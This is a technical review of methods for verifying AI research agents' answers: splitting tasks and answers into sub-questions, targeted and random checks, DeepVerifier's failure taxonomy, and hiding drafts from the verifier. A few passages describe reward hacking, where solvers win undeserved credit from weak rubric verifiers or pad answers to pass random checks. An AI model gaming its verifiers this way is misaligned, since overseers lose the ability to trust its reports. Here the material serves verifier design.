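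More recent comparisons are mixed. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step verification with voting over several solutions on 100 graduate-level science questions. They used multiple-choice questions because votes for option letters are easy to match. Both methods could decline to answer. The verifier accepted answers on 35% of its attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right. Voting over eight solutions, which used about as many output tokens (chunks of text that a model writes), also answered 35% of the questions, with 82.9% right. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance. Voting over 30 solutions, at about 1.6 times the verifier's total token budget, answered 41% of the questions, with 92.7% right.

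*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared decomposed verification with a vote over 1 to 64 whole-answer judgments. At the same approximate token budget and the same limit on false rejections, decomposition never had a lower catch rate. The test may favour decomposition slightly, because the paper plots the best setting at each budget and decomposition had more settings to choose from. The result doesn't show how decomposition compares with re-solving, because the other method was repeated judging. A few other comparisons used search tasks, including DeepVerifier's with a re-solving agent and *FineVerify*'s with majority voting.

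Voting works well only when the most common answer is right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) looked at problems on which a model had produced both right and wrong attempts. On the number puzzle Countdown, a trained verifier cut the rate of wrong choices from 24.7% under voting to 3.1%. On grade-school mathematics, the two methods were nearly equal. When the majority was right, voting chose a right answer 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%, which cancelled most of the verifier's gains on the other problems.

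Neither method can choose a right answer if none of the attempts produced one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models on a set of multiple-choice science questions and found that at least one model was right on nearly every question. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that no model answered correctly.

### When a second solution is the better check

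Re-solving suits short tasks because the verifier usually gets them right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, a verifier solves a three-step task 86% of the time and a 20-step task 36% of the time. It would therefore reject 14% of correct answers to the short task and 64% of correct answers to the long one. A narrow check also saves little work on a short task.

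A second solution can also be the better choice when the second model is a much stronger solver. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a second model either chose among a first model's eight answers to a question about a video or answered the question without seeing them. On the TempCompass benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached 87.2% by choosing, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. It did about one point better when it answered the questions itself, so the gain over the majority vote may reflect its ability to solve the questions rather than to check answers. The same doubt applies to the larger gain that Agrawal and colleagues got from gpt-oss-120b, because they did not measure how well it solved the problems directly.

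On the harder Video-Holmes benchmark, seeing the candidate answers helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.1% alone and 62.0% when choosing among them, compared with 58.9% for the vote. The much weaker Phi-3.5 improved from 32.5% to 51.8%, but still did worse than the vote. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, using Muse Spark lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

A different method can lower c even with the same model. In the publication example, a verifier that starts from a library catalogue won't repeat a mistake that came from a web profile, although the catalogue may have gaps of its own. The narrow check of the scientist's own list has the same advantage, and it lets the verifier accept a right answer without finding the 1998 paper again.

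## Deriving sub-questions from the task or from the answer

In the publication example, the verifier catches the agent's mistake only because one of its sub-questions requires checking the scientist's own list. That question came from the task, which was to find the earliest publication, while the other three came from the answer.

Questions based on the task and questions based on the answer miss different errors. A question based on a task requirement can expose an omission, because the verifier checks the requirement whether or not the answer mentions it. But such questions don't cover claims the answer adds. If the agent had also written that the 1998 paper won a prize, nothing in the task would lead the verifier to check that claim. Questions based on the answer's statements would catch a false claim about the prize but not an omission, such as the missing 1996 note.

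### Splitting the question

*FineVerify* takes its sub-questions only from the task. A language model rewrites the question as a list of short statements, with a placeholder where the answer will go. One example in the model's instructions asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions three given topics and has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who has a PhD. This question becomes eight statements, including one for each topic. The model must not add conditions, change the meaning of existing ones or try to answer the question. Questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, yield about 13 statements each, while those from three other benchmarks yield three or four.

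The solver then proposes a candidate answer, and the same model, acting as the verifier, fills the candidate into each statement and looks for evidence. It labels each statement "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". The verifier may use the solver's explanation only to choose search terms. A supported statement scores 1, any other statement scores 0, and the candidate's score is the average. In the main experiments, the solver makes up to four attempts, and the verifier checks every new candidate against the same list of statements. *FineVerify* returns the candidate with the highest score, and stops early if one scores 1.

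Suppose a question has 13 requirements. Three of four attempts produce the same candidate, which meets 10 of them, and the fourth produces a candidate that meets 12. A majority vote picks the first candidate, but *FineVerify* picks the second because it has the higher score (12/13, or 0.92, against 10/13, or 0.77).

Splitting doesn't help much with questions about the most, the least or the earliest. One of *FineVerify*'s examples asks which of three companies had the greatest reduction in operating expenses in 2023. *FineVerify* splits this into two statements: that the answer is one of the three companies, and that this company had the greatest reduction. The second statement repeats the original question, so the verifier still has nearly all the work to do. The split only ensures that the verifier doesn't skip that check.

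### How much the sub-questions add

*FineVerify* compared several ways of choosing an answer from the same four attempts, on 564 questions from four search benchmarks:

| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Majority vote | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| Whole-answer verification score | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Solver's own highest confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| Model merges the four attempts | 66.3% | 76.8% |
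| *FineVerify* | 67.4% | 76.9% |
| Perfect choice among the four | about 74% | about 82% |

The last row follows from *FineVerify*'s figures for how often each method chose a right answer when at least one attempt had produced one.

Most of the improvement comes from having four attempts to choose from. Picking the GPT-5-mini attempt with the highest self-reported confidence raises accuracy by 6.6 points without any verifier. The sub-questions add another 1.6 points, or 9 more correct answers out of 564. Compared with merging the attempts, they yield 6 more correct answers for GPT-5-mini and 1 more for Gemini 3 Flash.

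Comparison with the whole-answer score best isolates the effect of decomposition, because that verifier used the same model, candidates and search tools. *FineVerify* did better by 2.7 points with GPT-5-mini and 1.7 with Gemini 3 Flash. But the whole-answer verifier was also instructed to estimate what fraction of the requirements the evidence supported, so the experiment compares giving the model an explicit list of requirements with having it keep track of them itself. A verifier that only formed a general impression might have done worse.

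Gaps this small could partly be chance. On another 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions, *FineVerify* beat the whole-answer score by one question. The results with more attempts are stronger evidence. With *FineVerify*, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. Majority voting stayed nearly flat, and the methods that rely on one overall score improved early and then slowed or levelled off. More attempts produce more plausible wrong answers, so the verifier's ability to tell them from correct ones matters more.

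Verification with sub-questions in *FineVerify* cost $0.45 per question with GPT-5-mini, compared with $0.59 for the whole-answer score and $0.41 for a majority vote. The method saves money by stopping at the first candidate that passes every check and by not checking the same candidate twice.

### Why "not found" should not count as a pass

In *FineVerify*, wrong candidates from GPT-5-mini passed 43% of the checks and those from Gemini 3 Flash passed 81%, in a sample of five wrong candidates per model. Gemini's wrong candidates failed only about three of 17 checks on average. If the split had left out the requirements they failed, these wrong answers would have passed every check.

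A wrong candidate usually fails because the verifier finds no evidence for it, and rarely because a source contradicts it. Of the 60 checks on GPT-5-mini's wrong candidates, 31 returned "not found" and 3 returned "contradicted". This is expected, because web pages rarely mention which prizes a person didn't win. When *FineVerify* counted "not found" as a pass, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, about the same as with a single attempt. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2 points. Giving "not found" half a point made almost no difference for either model.

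The strict rule sometimes penalises correct answers. One question depended on whether Finland was among the ten OECD countries with the most mammography machines per person in 2023. It was, but the OECD's page shows 2022 by default, and readers have to click a control to see 2023. The verifier could read only the default page, so it marked the statement "not found".

The labels also led human reviewers to ten faulty questions among 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. Four contained a condition that the intended answer didn't meet or that the evidence didn't settle. The other six had more than one acceptable answer. For example, one asked for a book about an addictive substance made from a flower and gave clues about the author. The author had written two such books, and both passed every check. Sub-questions derived from the task can't be used to choose between two answers that meet all its requirements.

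### Requirements that nobody stated

*FineVerify* works with questions that state their conditions and have short answers. But a request for a research report rarely lists everything the report should contain. Someone who asks for an explanation of a medical treatment will probably expect it to cover side effects, even without asking for them.

A rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, can make such expectations explicit. Each criterion works as a sub-question. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 101 research requests and had people with experience in designing and evaluating such tasks write 2,593 criteria for them. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, where 4 and 5 mark essential requirements and negative weights penalise faults such as false statements or digressions. The best of the three commercial research agents they tested earned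 67.7% of the available points. About half of all failures were missed implicit requirements or failures to connect information from different sources.

Writing and reviewing this material took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request. That is reasonable for a benchmark but not for a question that someone asks once. Language models can write rubrics much faster, but they may make good ones worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the human-written criteria with qualifiers and examples, agreement between model graders and human graders fell by 15 to 22 points. Short examples written by people raised agreement by 1 to 4 points.

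Another option is to take the criteria from something experts have written. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which has 21,400 research questions with about 7.5 criteria each, many of them drawn from survey articles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists a benchmark with 9,430 yes-or-no criteria from investigative articles. But this works only for topics that an expert has already covered.

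### Splitting the answer

Sub-questions from the answer need no such preparation, because the answer supplies the statements to check. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used this approach to measure how much of what language models write is true. They asked models for short biographies, broke each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements that each contain one piece of information), and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. The ChatGPT of that time scored 58%, with about 35 facts per biography. Min and colleagues checked individual facts instead of whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

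*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the score: that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't conflict with itself, and that every fact is equally important. The last assumption is convenient but clearly false in many answers, since it gives a wrong diagnosis the same weight as a wrong middle name. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rate the importance of 678 statements from ChatGPT's answers. The annotators put 419 in the top category, 227 in the middle and 32 at the bottom.

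FActScore also doesn't penalise omissions, so a biography of one true sentence scores 100%. SAFE, a 2024 system, partly addressed this. It splits an answer into statements, rewrites each one to make sense by itself, and looks it up with Google Search. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the measure used with it, F1@K, which combines the share of supported statements with a form of recall. This recall is the number of supported statements divided by K, the number a reader would want, capped at 100%.

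If K is 64 and an answer makes 40 statements, of which 32 are supported, precision is 80%, recall is 50% and F1@K is 62%. The choice of measure can change which model looks best. In the original tests, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo's was 95.0%.

This kind of recall counts statements regardless of their content. A biography of a physicist could contain 64 supported statements about schools, addresses and hobbies, never mention physics, and still get full marks. A verifier needs a question based on the task, or on what a biography should contain, to notice the omission.

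### How a split goes wrong

Splits can go wrong in at least five ways. The first four examples below come from *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Fault | Original statement | Result of the split | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and won three honours there | The whole statement, unsplit | The verifier accepts it on evidence of the honours and a fellowship, which don't show attendance |
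| Too fine | Harrison Ford's date of birth is July 13, 1942 | "1942 is a year", "July is a month" | The verifier spends its time on trivial statements |
| Spurious | Ford's mother was a radio actress and his father an advertising executive | Ford's father was a radio actress | The verifier rejects a true statement |
| Incomplete | California and New York banned plastic bags | California banned plastic bags | Nobody checks New York |
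| Stripped of context | Canada is a constitutional monarchy and has no king | "It does not have a king" | The verifier doesn't know which country to look up |

Splits that are too coarse or incomplete mostly let errors through, while spurious statements mostly cause false rejections. A split that is too fine can do either, depending on the combination rule. If scores are averaged, an answer with two real claims, one of them false, gets 50%, but adding eight trivial truths raises that to 90%. If every statement has to pass, each trivial one adds another chance of rejecting a right answer. In the Harrison Ford example, the verifier rejected the true sentence after the overly fine split, perhaps because it found no evidence that 1942 is a year.

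Missing context can be harder to spot than an unexplained "it". Wang and colleagues' example also includes the claim that Queen Elizabeth II was queen of "15 other Commonwealth realms". The word "other" makes sense only to a reader who knows that the previous sentence was about Canada, so the splitter has to add the country.

Splitting a question can also introduce errors, although this was rare in *FineVerify*. Reviewers found no errors in 30 splits by GPT-5-mini and one in 30 by Gemini 3 Flash. The question in that one described an author who "was nominated twice for a writing award". Gemini split this into a nomination for one award and a nomination for a different award, so an author nominated twice for the same award would meet the original condition but fail the second check.

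### How small the pieces should be

Sub-claims have no standard size. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) shows how four methods split the same two sentences about the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini. FActScore's method produced 8 statements, the paper's own DyDecomp produced 2, and the other two methods produced 11 and 7.

The DyDecomp paper argues that the best statement size depends on the verifier. A version of Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages was most confident when each statement contained one fact. A small model trained for fact-checking, also with retrieved passages, was most confident when each contained four facts. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false", and it tracked accuracy closely in the paper's tests. DyDecomp trains a small program to decide when to split a statement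 in two, and rewards it when the verifier is more confident about the halves than about the whole.

Lu, Ziems and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 12 percentage points, but only on claims written by Perplexity's search assistant. On claims by ChatGPT, the verifier's confidence rose but its overall accuracy did not. On the ChatGPT claims that contained four facts, it did worse with DyDecomp than with any other splitter. With retrieved passages, for example, its accuracy was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% with the others.

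Some of this pattern may come from the test data. The verifier accepted a claim only if every piece passed, so fewer pieces gave it fewer chances to reject. When the verifier had no retrieved passages, several of the other splitters scored exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-fact claims and 39.2% on Perplexity's, which are probably the scores for rejecting every claim. If so, most of the ChatGPT claims were false and most of the Perplexity claims were true. A method that made the verifier accept more claims would then gain accuracy on Perplexity's text and lose it on ChatGPT's, even if its splits were no better.

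Magomere and colleagues had a Llama model with 405 billion parameters split thousands of sentences into sub-claims, then trained one with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The smaller model picks out the part of a sentence that can be checked, rewrites it to stand by itself, notes relations such as cause or time order, and then splits it. They trained it further by rewarding it when its output had the right format, when the verifier reached the correct verdict, and when another model judged each sub-claim clear, complete and faithful to the original.

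Rewarding only format and correct verdicts made the splits coarser. The score rose on claims like those used in training but fell on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers to more varied questions. Even with all three rewards, the trained splitter scored lower on FELM (67.2%) than the same model given only instructions (68.6%).

Across all six test settings, though, the trained splitter did best:

| Splitter | Average sub-claims | Score |
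|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| Small model, instructions only | 7.8 | 69.2% |
| Large model, instructions only | 8.7 | 71.1% |
| Small model, trained | 8.1 | 71.8% |

The score is the average of two F1 values, one for supported claims and one for unsupported claims. Training raised the small model's score by 2.6 points, enough to match a model about 50 times its size. The coarsest and finest splits both did badly, but the methods also differ in other ways.

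None of these splitters worked well on the longest texts, a set of answers from Microsoft's Copilot. With DyDecomp, the verifier had a catch rate of 8% and a false rejection rate of 6%. With the trained splitter, the catch rate was 50% and the false rejection rate 39%. A verifier that rejected answers at random would have equal rates, so neither did much better than chance.

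## Selecting the sub-questions most likely to expose an error

A long answer can contain more statements than a verifier can practically check. A short biography can contain dozens, and a research report may have several times as many. The verifier then has to choose which ones to check, and even very accurate checks can be wasted if it chooses badly.

### Three checks for ten statements

Suppose an answer makes ten statements, exactly one of them false. Experience with the solver suggests a 70% chance that the false one is among three particular statements. Each check catches a false statement 90% of the time and wrongly fails a true one 5% of the time.

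Three checks chosen at random include the false statement 30% of the time, so they find the error 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9). Three checks aimed at the risky statements find it 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). Checking all ten statements finds it 90% of the time, but gives the verifier more chances to fail a true statement. If one failed check is enough to reject an answer, an answer with no errors passes all ten checks only 60% of the time.

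| Checks | Finds the error | Rejects a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 27% | 14% |
| Three targeted | 63% | 14% |
| All ten | 90% | 40% |

A check can also reject a wrong answer by mistake, by failing one of its true statements. With these rejections included, the catch rates are 37%, 68% and 94%.

Checking all ten statements instead of only the three risky ones is more worthwhile when more of the answers are wrong. If 20 out of 200 answers are wrong, the seven extra checks find the error in about five more wrong answers but reject about 46 more right ones. If 100 out of 200 are wrong, they find the error in 27 more and reject 26 more right ones.

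The advantage of targeting depends on the 70% estimate. Targeted checks do better than random ones as long as the chosen statements carry more than 30% of the risk. If they carry only 10%, targeted checks find the error 9% of the time.

### Choosing questions from the solver's record

Wan and colleagues used a study of failures to design how DeepVerifier estimates where errors are likely. They ran the research agent Cognitive Kernel-Pro, using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 90 tasks that required collecting and combining information from the web. The agent took 2,997 steps, such as searching, clicking and planning. Its ratio of right to wrong answers was 0.96, which implies 44 right and 46 wrong.

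For each wrong answer, two annotators compared the agent's record with a human reference solution and marked every error. Their merged lists contained 555 errors, or about 12 per wrong answer. Starting from a sample of 50, annotators sorted the errors into a taxonomy of five classes and thirteen subclasses. The largest class covers errors in finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches. Reasoning errors are the second largest class, and include premature conclusions, misinterpretation and overconfident claims. The other three classes are misunderstanding the task, faulty actions such as using the wrong tool, and running out of steps, often after an early mistake.

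To check a new answer, DeepVerifier first has a language model summarise the agent's record. The records in the study averaged 8.2 million tokens, more than any model could read at once. For each step, the summary lists the sources the agent opened and the facts, numbers or quotations it took from them. The summary is meant to describe what the agent did without judging it.

The model then compares the summary with the taxonomy and pairs each suspicious behaviour with a known type of failure. It uses these pairs to write up to three yes-or-no follow-up questions, each tied to a particular source. Another agent, which can search the web, take screenshots and run code, answers them one at a time. A judge then reads the task, the answer, the summary and the results of the checks, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). A score of 1 or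 2 counts as a rejection.

In the publication example, the summary would show that the agent took the 1998 paper from a profile page and never opened the scientist's own publication list. Relying on a secondary source is a known failure, so the obvious follow-up question is whether the list shows anything before 1998. DeepVerifier wouldn't need to ask whether the 1998 paper exists.

DeepVerifier is unlikely to generate a question about the agent's mistake if the summary leaves out the step where it happened, or if the mistake resembles nothing in the taxonomy. Selection also takes compute, since a model has to process that long record before writing three short questions.

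### What the sub-questions added

Wan and colleagues compared DeepVerifier with two simpler verifiers on GAIA-Web, the part of the GAIA benchmark for AI assistants that requires web browsing. One was an agent that could search but had no sub-questions to guide it. The other was a language-model judge that could not search. All three used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published percentages fit a set of 90 answers, 42 wrong and 48 right:

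| Verifier | Wrong answers caught (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) | Correct verdicts (of 90) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 | 68 | 73% |
| Agent without decomposition | 20 | 3 | 65 | 62% |
| Judge without search | 6 | 0 | 54 | 25% |

DeepVerifier caught ten more wrong answers than the agent without decomposition but also rejected seven more right ones, so it gave only three more correct verdicts, which could easily be chance. Its F1 is 12 points higher, but F1 makes the difference look larger because it doesn't count the right answers a verifier accepts.

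DeepVerifier is the better choice for someone who will rely on whatever the verifier accepts. It accepted 50 answers, of which 76% were right, while the agent without decomposition accepted 67, of which 67% were right. The two verifiers are about equally good for someone who minds rejecting a right answer as much as accepting a wrong one.

DeepVerifier rejects more answers than the agent without decomposition, but that explains only part of its higher catch rate. If the agent had also rejected a random 16% of the answers it accepted, it would have rejected about ten right answers, as DeepVerifier did, but caught only three or four more wrong ones instead of ten. The comparison covers only one setting for each verifier, though, and the agent might have closed part of the gap with a stricter cut-off.

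Wan and colleagues report that the agent without sub-questions tended to solve the whole task again, and that this exposed it to the solver's reasoning errors. But its verdicts don't look like those of an independent second attempt, which would reject every right answer it failed to reproduce. The solver got 53% of these tasks right, so an equally able verifier working independently would have rejected about 22 of the 48 right answers. This agent rejected 3. It also accepted 22 of the 42 wrong answers.

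The verifier rejected few correct answers but missed many errors, which suggests that it followed the solver's reasoning. Task difficulty may explain part of this pattern, because the tasks the solver got right were probably easy, and a second attempt would often succeed on them too. But three failures in 48 is very few for an agent that solves about half of such tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence against letting a verifier read the solver's work than against solving the task again from scratch.

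### Sending the errors back to the solver

DeepVerifier can also use its findings to help the agent try again. When the judge rejects an answer, it writes a short reflection and up to three instructions for the next attempt, and it can suggest the right answer if the checks have already found it. This repeats until the verifier accepts an answer or the agent reaches the retry limit, which was ten rounds in these experiments.

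| Test | Before feedback | Best round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-Web, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.1% | 63.3% (round 4) | 62.2% |
| XBench-DeepSearch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 47% (round 2) | 44% |
| BrowseComp, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 10% (rounds 2 and 3) | 9% |
| All of GAIA, GPT-4.1 | 29.5% | 32.5% (rounds 2 and 6) | 31.9% |

On GAIA-Web, the number of correct answers rose from 46 to 57 out of 90, then fell to 56. On XBench-DeepSearch, accuracy fell from 47% after two rounds to 41% after three, which erased the entire gain, then recovered to 45% after four. The best round overstates the gain a user should expect, because nobody knows in advance which round will be best.

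Accuracy peaks early because the feedback has two opposite effects. The agent corrects many wrong answers in the first few rounds but few after that. The verifier also sometimes rejects a right answer, which the agent then replaces with a wrong one. Wan and colleagues found that these replacements were less common than corrections but continued through the later rounds.

Wrong answers that the verifier accepts on the first check never get a second attempt. If the rates from the earlier comparison applied here, the verifier would have accepted 12 of the 42 wrong answers, so even perfect retries could not have raised the number of correct answers above 78 out of 90. The best round reached only 57. Many of the rejected answers must therefore have stayed wrong or been replaced by other wrong answers.

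Retrying until the verifier accepts also makes acceptance less informative. Suppose the agent never finds the right answer, and each new wrong answer has a 29% chance of passing, as in the comparison. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them within ten checks is 97%. The true figure could be lower, because the agent may repeat a wrong answer that the verifier keeps rejecting, but an answer accepted on the tenth attempt still deserves less trust than one accepted on the first.

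The solver must also be able to use the feedback. GPT-4.1 gained only about two points over ten rounds. Wan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of general agent data and 4,646 examples from DeepVerifier's correct verdicts. It gained 5.5 points on GAIA, while a similar model trained on the general data alone gained 2.6. All these figures measure the complete loop, including its extra attempts and suggested answers, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right questions.

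### Where a list of known failures falls short

The annotators looked for errors only in failed attempts, so the taxonomy doesn't measure how often the same behaviour occurs in successful ones. Suppose an agent relies on a secondary source in 60% of its failures and 50% of its successes. If half of its answers are wrong, spotting a secondary source raises the probability of an error only from 50% to 55%. The taxonomy also doesn't identify which errors matter most. There were about 12 error points per wrong answer, so many of them probably had no effect on the result.

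The annotators probably missed some errors too. On average, 63% of one annotator's error points overlapped with the other's. If they worked independently and their lists were about equally long, each found about 63% of all the errors, and the merged list contains about 86%. If some errors are hard for anybody to notice, the merged list is less complete. Wan and colleagues call the taxonomy "automatically constructed" in their abstract, but people annotated and sorted the errors, so building one for a different agent would take similar work.

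A different agent may well need a new taxonomy. All 555 error points came from a single agent running a single model, and the comparison of verifiers used that same agent and model. The tests used different tasks from those behind the taxonomy, so they show that it carries over to new questions, but they provide much less evidence that it carries over to new agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 date from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. An agent that no longer relies on generic searches will still make mistakes, but a taxonomy based on an older agent's errors may not help find them.

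A verifier can also change which kinds of errors a solver makes. If developers train the solver to avoid what the verifier flags, a larger share of the remaining errors will be of kinds that the verifier doesn't look for. The same can happen when the verifier checks the right things but judges them badly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models rewarded in training when a verifier finds that their responses meet a rubric. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

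However, the two verifiers made nearly the same mix of mistakes. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, treated missing content as present, and accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Using a stronger verifier therefore reduced undeserved credit, but the solver could still get it in the same ways.

### Adding random checks

Random checks don't depend on a theory of where the errors are, so they can find errors that the taxonomy leaves out. They are also unpredictable, so a solver can't prepare for them. But a few random checks are unlikely to find a rare error in a long answer.

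Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much a random sample of checks is worth. If an answer makes n statements, f of them false, and the verifier checks b at random without ever misjudging one, it misses every error with probability

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b statements from n. With 10 statements, 2 false ones and 5 checks, this is the chance that both false statements are among the five left unchecked, which is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. With 80 statements it is 75/80 × 74/79, or 88%.

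A pass is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the answer is longer. Suppose half of all answers contain two false statements and the other half contain none. A 10-statement answer that passes five random checks has an 82% chance of being fully correct. For an 80-statement answer the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% before any checks. The share of all answers that pass rises from 61% to 94%, which can look like improvement even though each pass is weaker evidence. A solver can produce this effect by padding an answer with true but unimportant statements.

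A verifier needs more checks when accepting an answer with errors would do more harm. If accepting such an answer does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the verifier should accept only answers that are at least 80% likely to be correct. Reaching 80% takes 5 random checks for an answer with 10 statements and 40 for an answer with 80 statements. Reaching 90% takes 7 and 53 checks, respectively.

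These figures are for a longer answer that still has only two errors. If one statement in five is false at every length, five checks work almost as well on long answers, and an 80-statement answer that passes them has a 76% probability of being fully correct. Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations with statements from two fact-checking datasets, and the results closely matched the formula. But they used the datasets' labels as a perfect checker, so the match confirms the arithmetic and provides little evidence about how errors are distributed in real answers.

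When the budget is small, replacing a targeted check with a random one greatly reduces the chance of finding an error if the risk estimates are right, and gives only modest protection if they are wrong. In the example with ten statements, suppose the three risky ones are equally risky, and the verifier replaces one of its three targeted checks with a check of a statement picked at random from the other seven. Its chance of finding the error falls from 63% to 48%. If the solver's errors have shifted to other statements, so that the three now carry only 10% of the risk, the same swap raises the chance from 9% to 16.5%.

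Random checks are more useful for finding out what targeted checks miss. Suppose a verifier has accepted 1,000 answers after checking three of the ten statements in each. It then checks one of the seven remaining statements in each answer, chosen at random, and finds 18 real errors. Each check catches 90% of false statements, so about 20 of the 1,000 sampled statements were false, or 2%. If no answer contains more than one error among its seven remaining statements, about 14% of the accepted answers contain an error.

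If the check wrongly fails 5% of true statements, about 49 true statements in the sample would fail along with the 18 errors, and somebody would have to review all 67 failures to find the real errors. This takes work, but the real errors also show which kinds of mistake the taxonomy lacks. If the verifier repeats the exercise every few months, a rising error rate would suggest that the solver is making different kinds of mistake.

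### Weighing how much a check matters

DeepVerifier starts from the solver's behaviour, but a verifier can also start from the statements in the answer and estimate how much an error in each one would matter. Suppose a medical report has a 20% chance of containing a misspelt name and a 2% chance of containing a wrong dose, but the wrong dose would do 100 times as much harm. The expected harm from the dose is then ten times as large, so a verifier with one check left should use it on the dose.

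StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a workflow that plans its checks this way. One agent extracts the statements to verify, such as dates, places, central figures and claims about causes. A planning agent assesses how necessary each check is, chooses the type of source it requires, and orders the checks by how the statements depend on each other. In the publication example, a sensible plan would first confirm that the publication list belongs to the right scientist, because looking for earlier papers on the list of someone else with the same name would be useless.

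In StepFun's system, one agent searches several sources, and another revises the plan in light of the results. The last agent labels each statement as supported, refuted or doubtful and cites the evidence. DeepVerifier doesn't revise its plan, because it writes all its questions before it sees any answers. If its first check showed that the 1998 paper was by someone else with the same name, it would still ask the other questions.

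StepFun used this workflow to produce training examples for a research model with 32 billion parameters. Another model filtered out examples whose conclusions were inconsistent with the evidence cited for them, but this filter can't detect whether the planning agent skipped a statement that needed checking. The trained model scored 61.4% on *ResearchRubrics*, close to the commercial research agents from OpenAI and Google, but that score reflects all of its training, so it doesn't show how much the planning helped.

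## Answering a sub-question from evidence

A verifier's answer to a sub-question depends partly on what else it can see. In the publication example, a verifier that starts with the research agent's record will read about the 12-page paper from 1998 several times before it opens a source. It may then look for confirmation of that answer and skim past a list that contradicts it. A verifier that gets only the scientist's publication list and the question "What is the first entry?" has no earlier answer to repeat.

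### Hiding the draft

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested how much it helps to hide the solver's answer. In their method, a single language model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the draft, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In one illustration, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, the model answers Chicago and Boston, and the revised list leaves both out.

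In the simplest version, the model writes and answers the questions with the draft in view. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other questions. A third version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks any conflict. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried all three on short biographies by Llama 65B, a model from 2023, and used an automated FActScore to estimate how many facts Wikipedia supports:

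| Version | Facts per biography | Supported | Supported facts (approx.) | Unsupported facts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Draft in view | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Draft hidden | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Draft hidden, then compared | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. An independent answer helps little if the model misses that it contradicts the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test the comparison step on answers written with the draft visible, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7 points depends on hiding the draft.

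Hiding the draft made a larger difference on 56 questions that asked for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. The drafts contained about 33 correct names and 165 wrong ones. When the model could see the draft while answering the sub-questions, revision removed about 110 wrong names and 10 correct ones. When the draft was hidden, revision removed about 127 wrong names and 12 correct ones. If we assume that revision only deleted names, hiding the draft raised the catch rate from 67% to 77% and the false rejection rate from 30% to 36%.

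The wording of a question can also reveal the draft answer. "Was Michael Bloomberg born in New York?" contains the claim being tested, while "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" does not. On a harder set of 55 list questions, 22% of the names in the final lists were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. When the draft was visible, both kinds of question gave 15%. The gap is small, but it fits a few examples in which ChatGPT agreed with whatever a yes-or-no question suggested. In the publication example, it would be safer to ask how long the 1998 paper is than whether it is 12 pages long.

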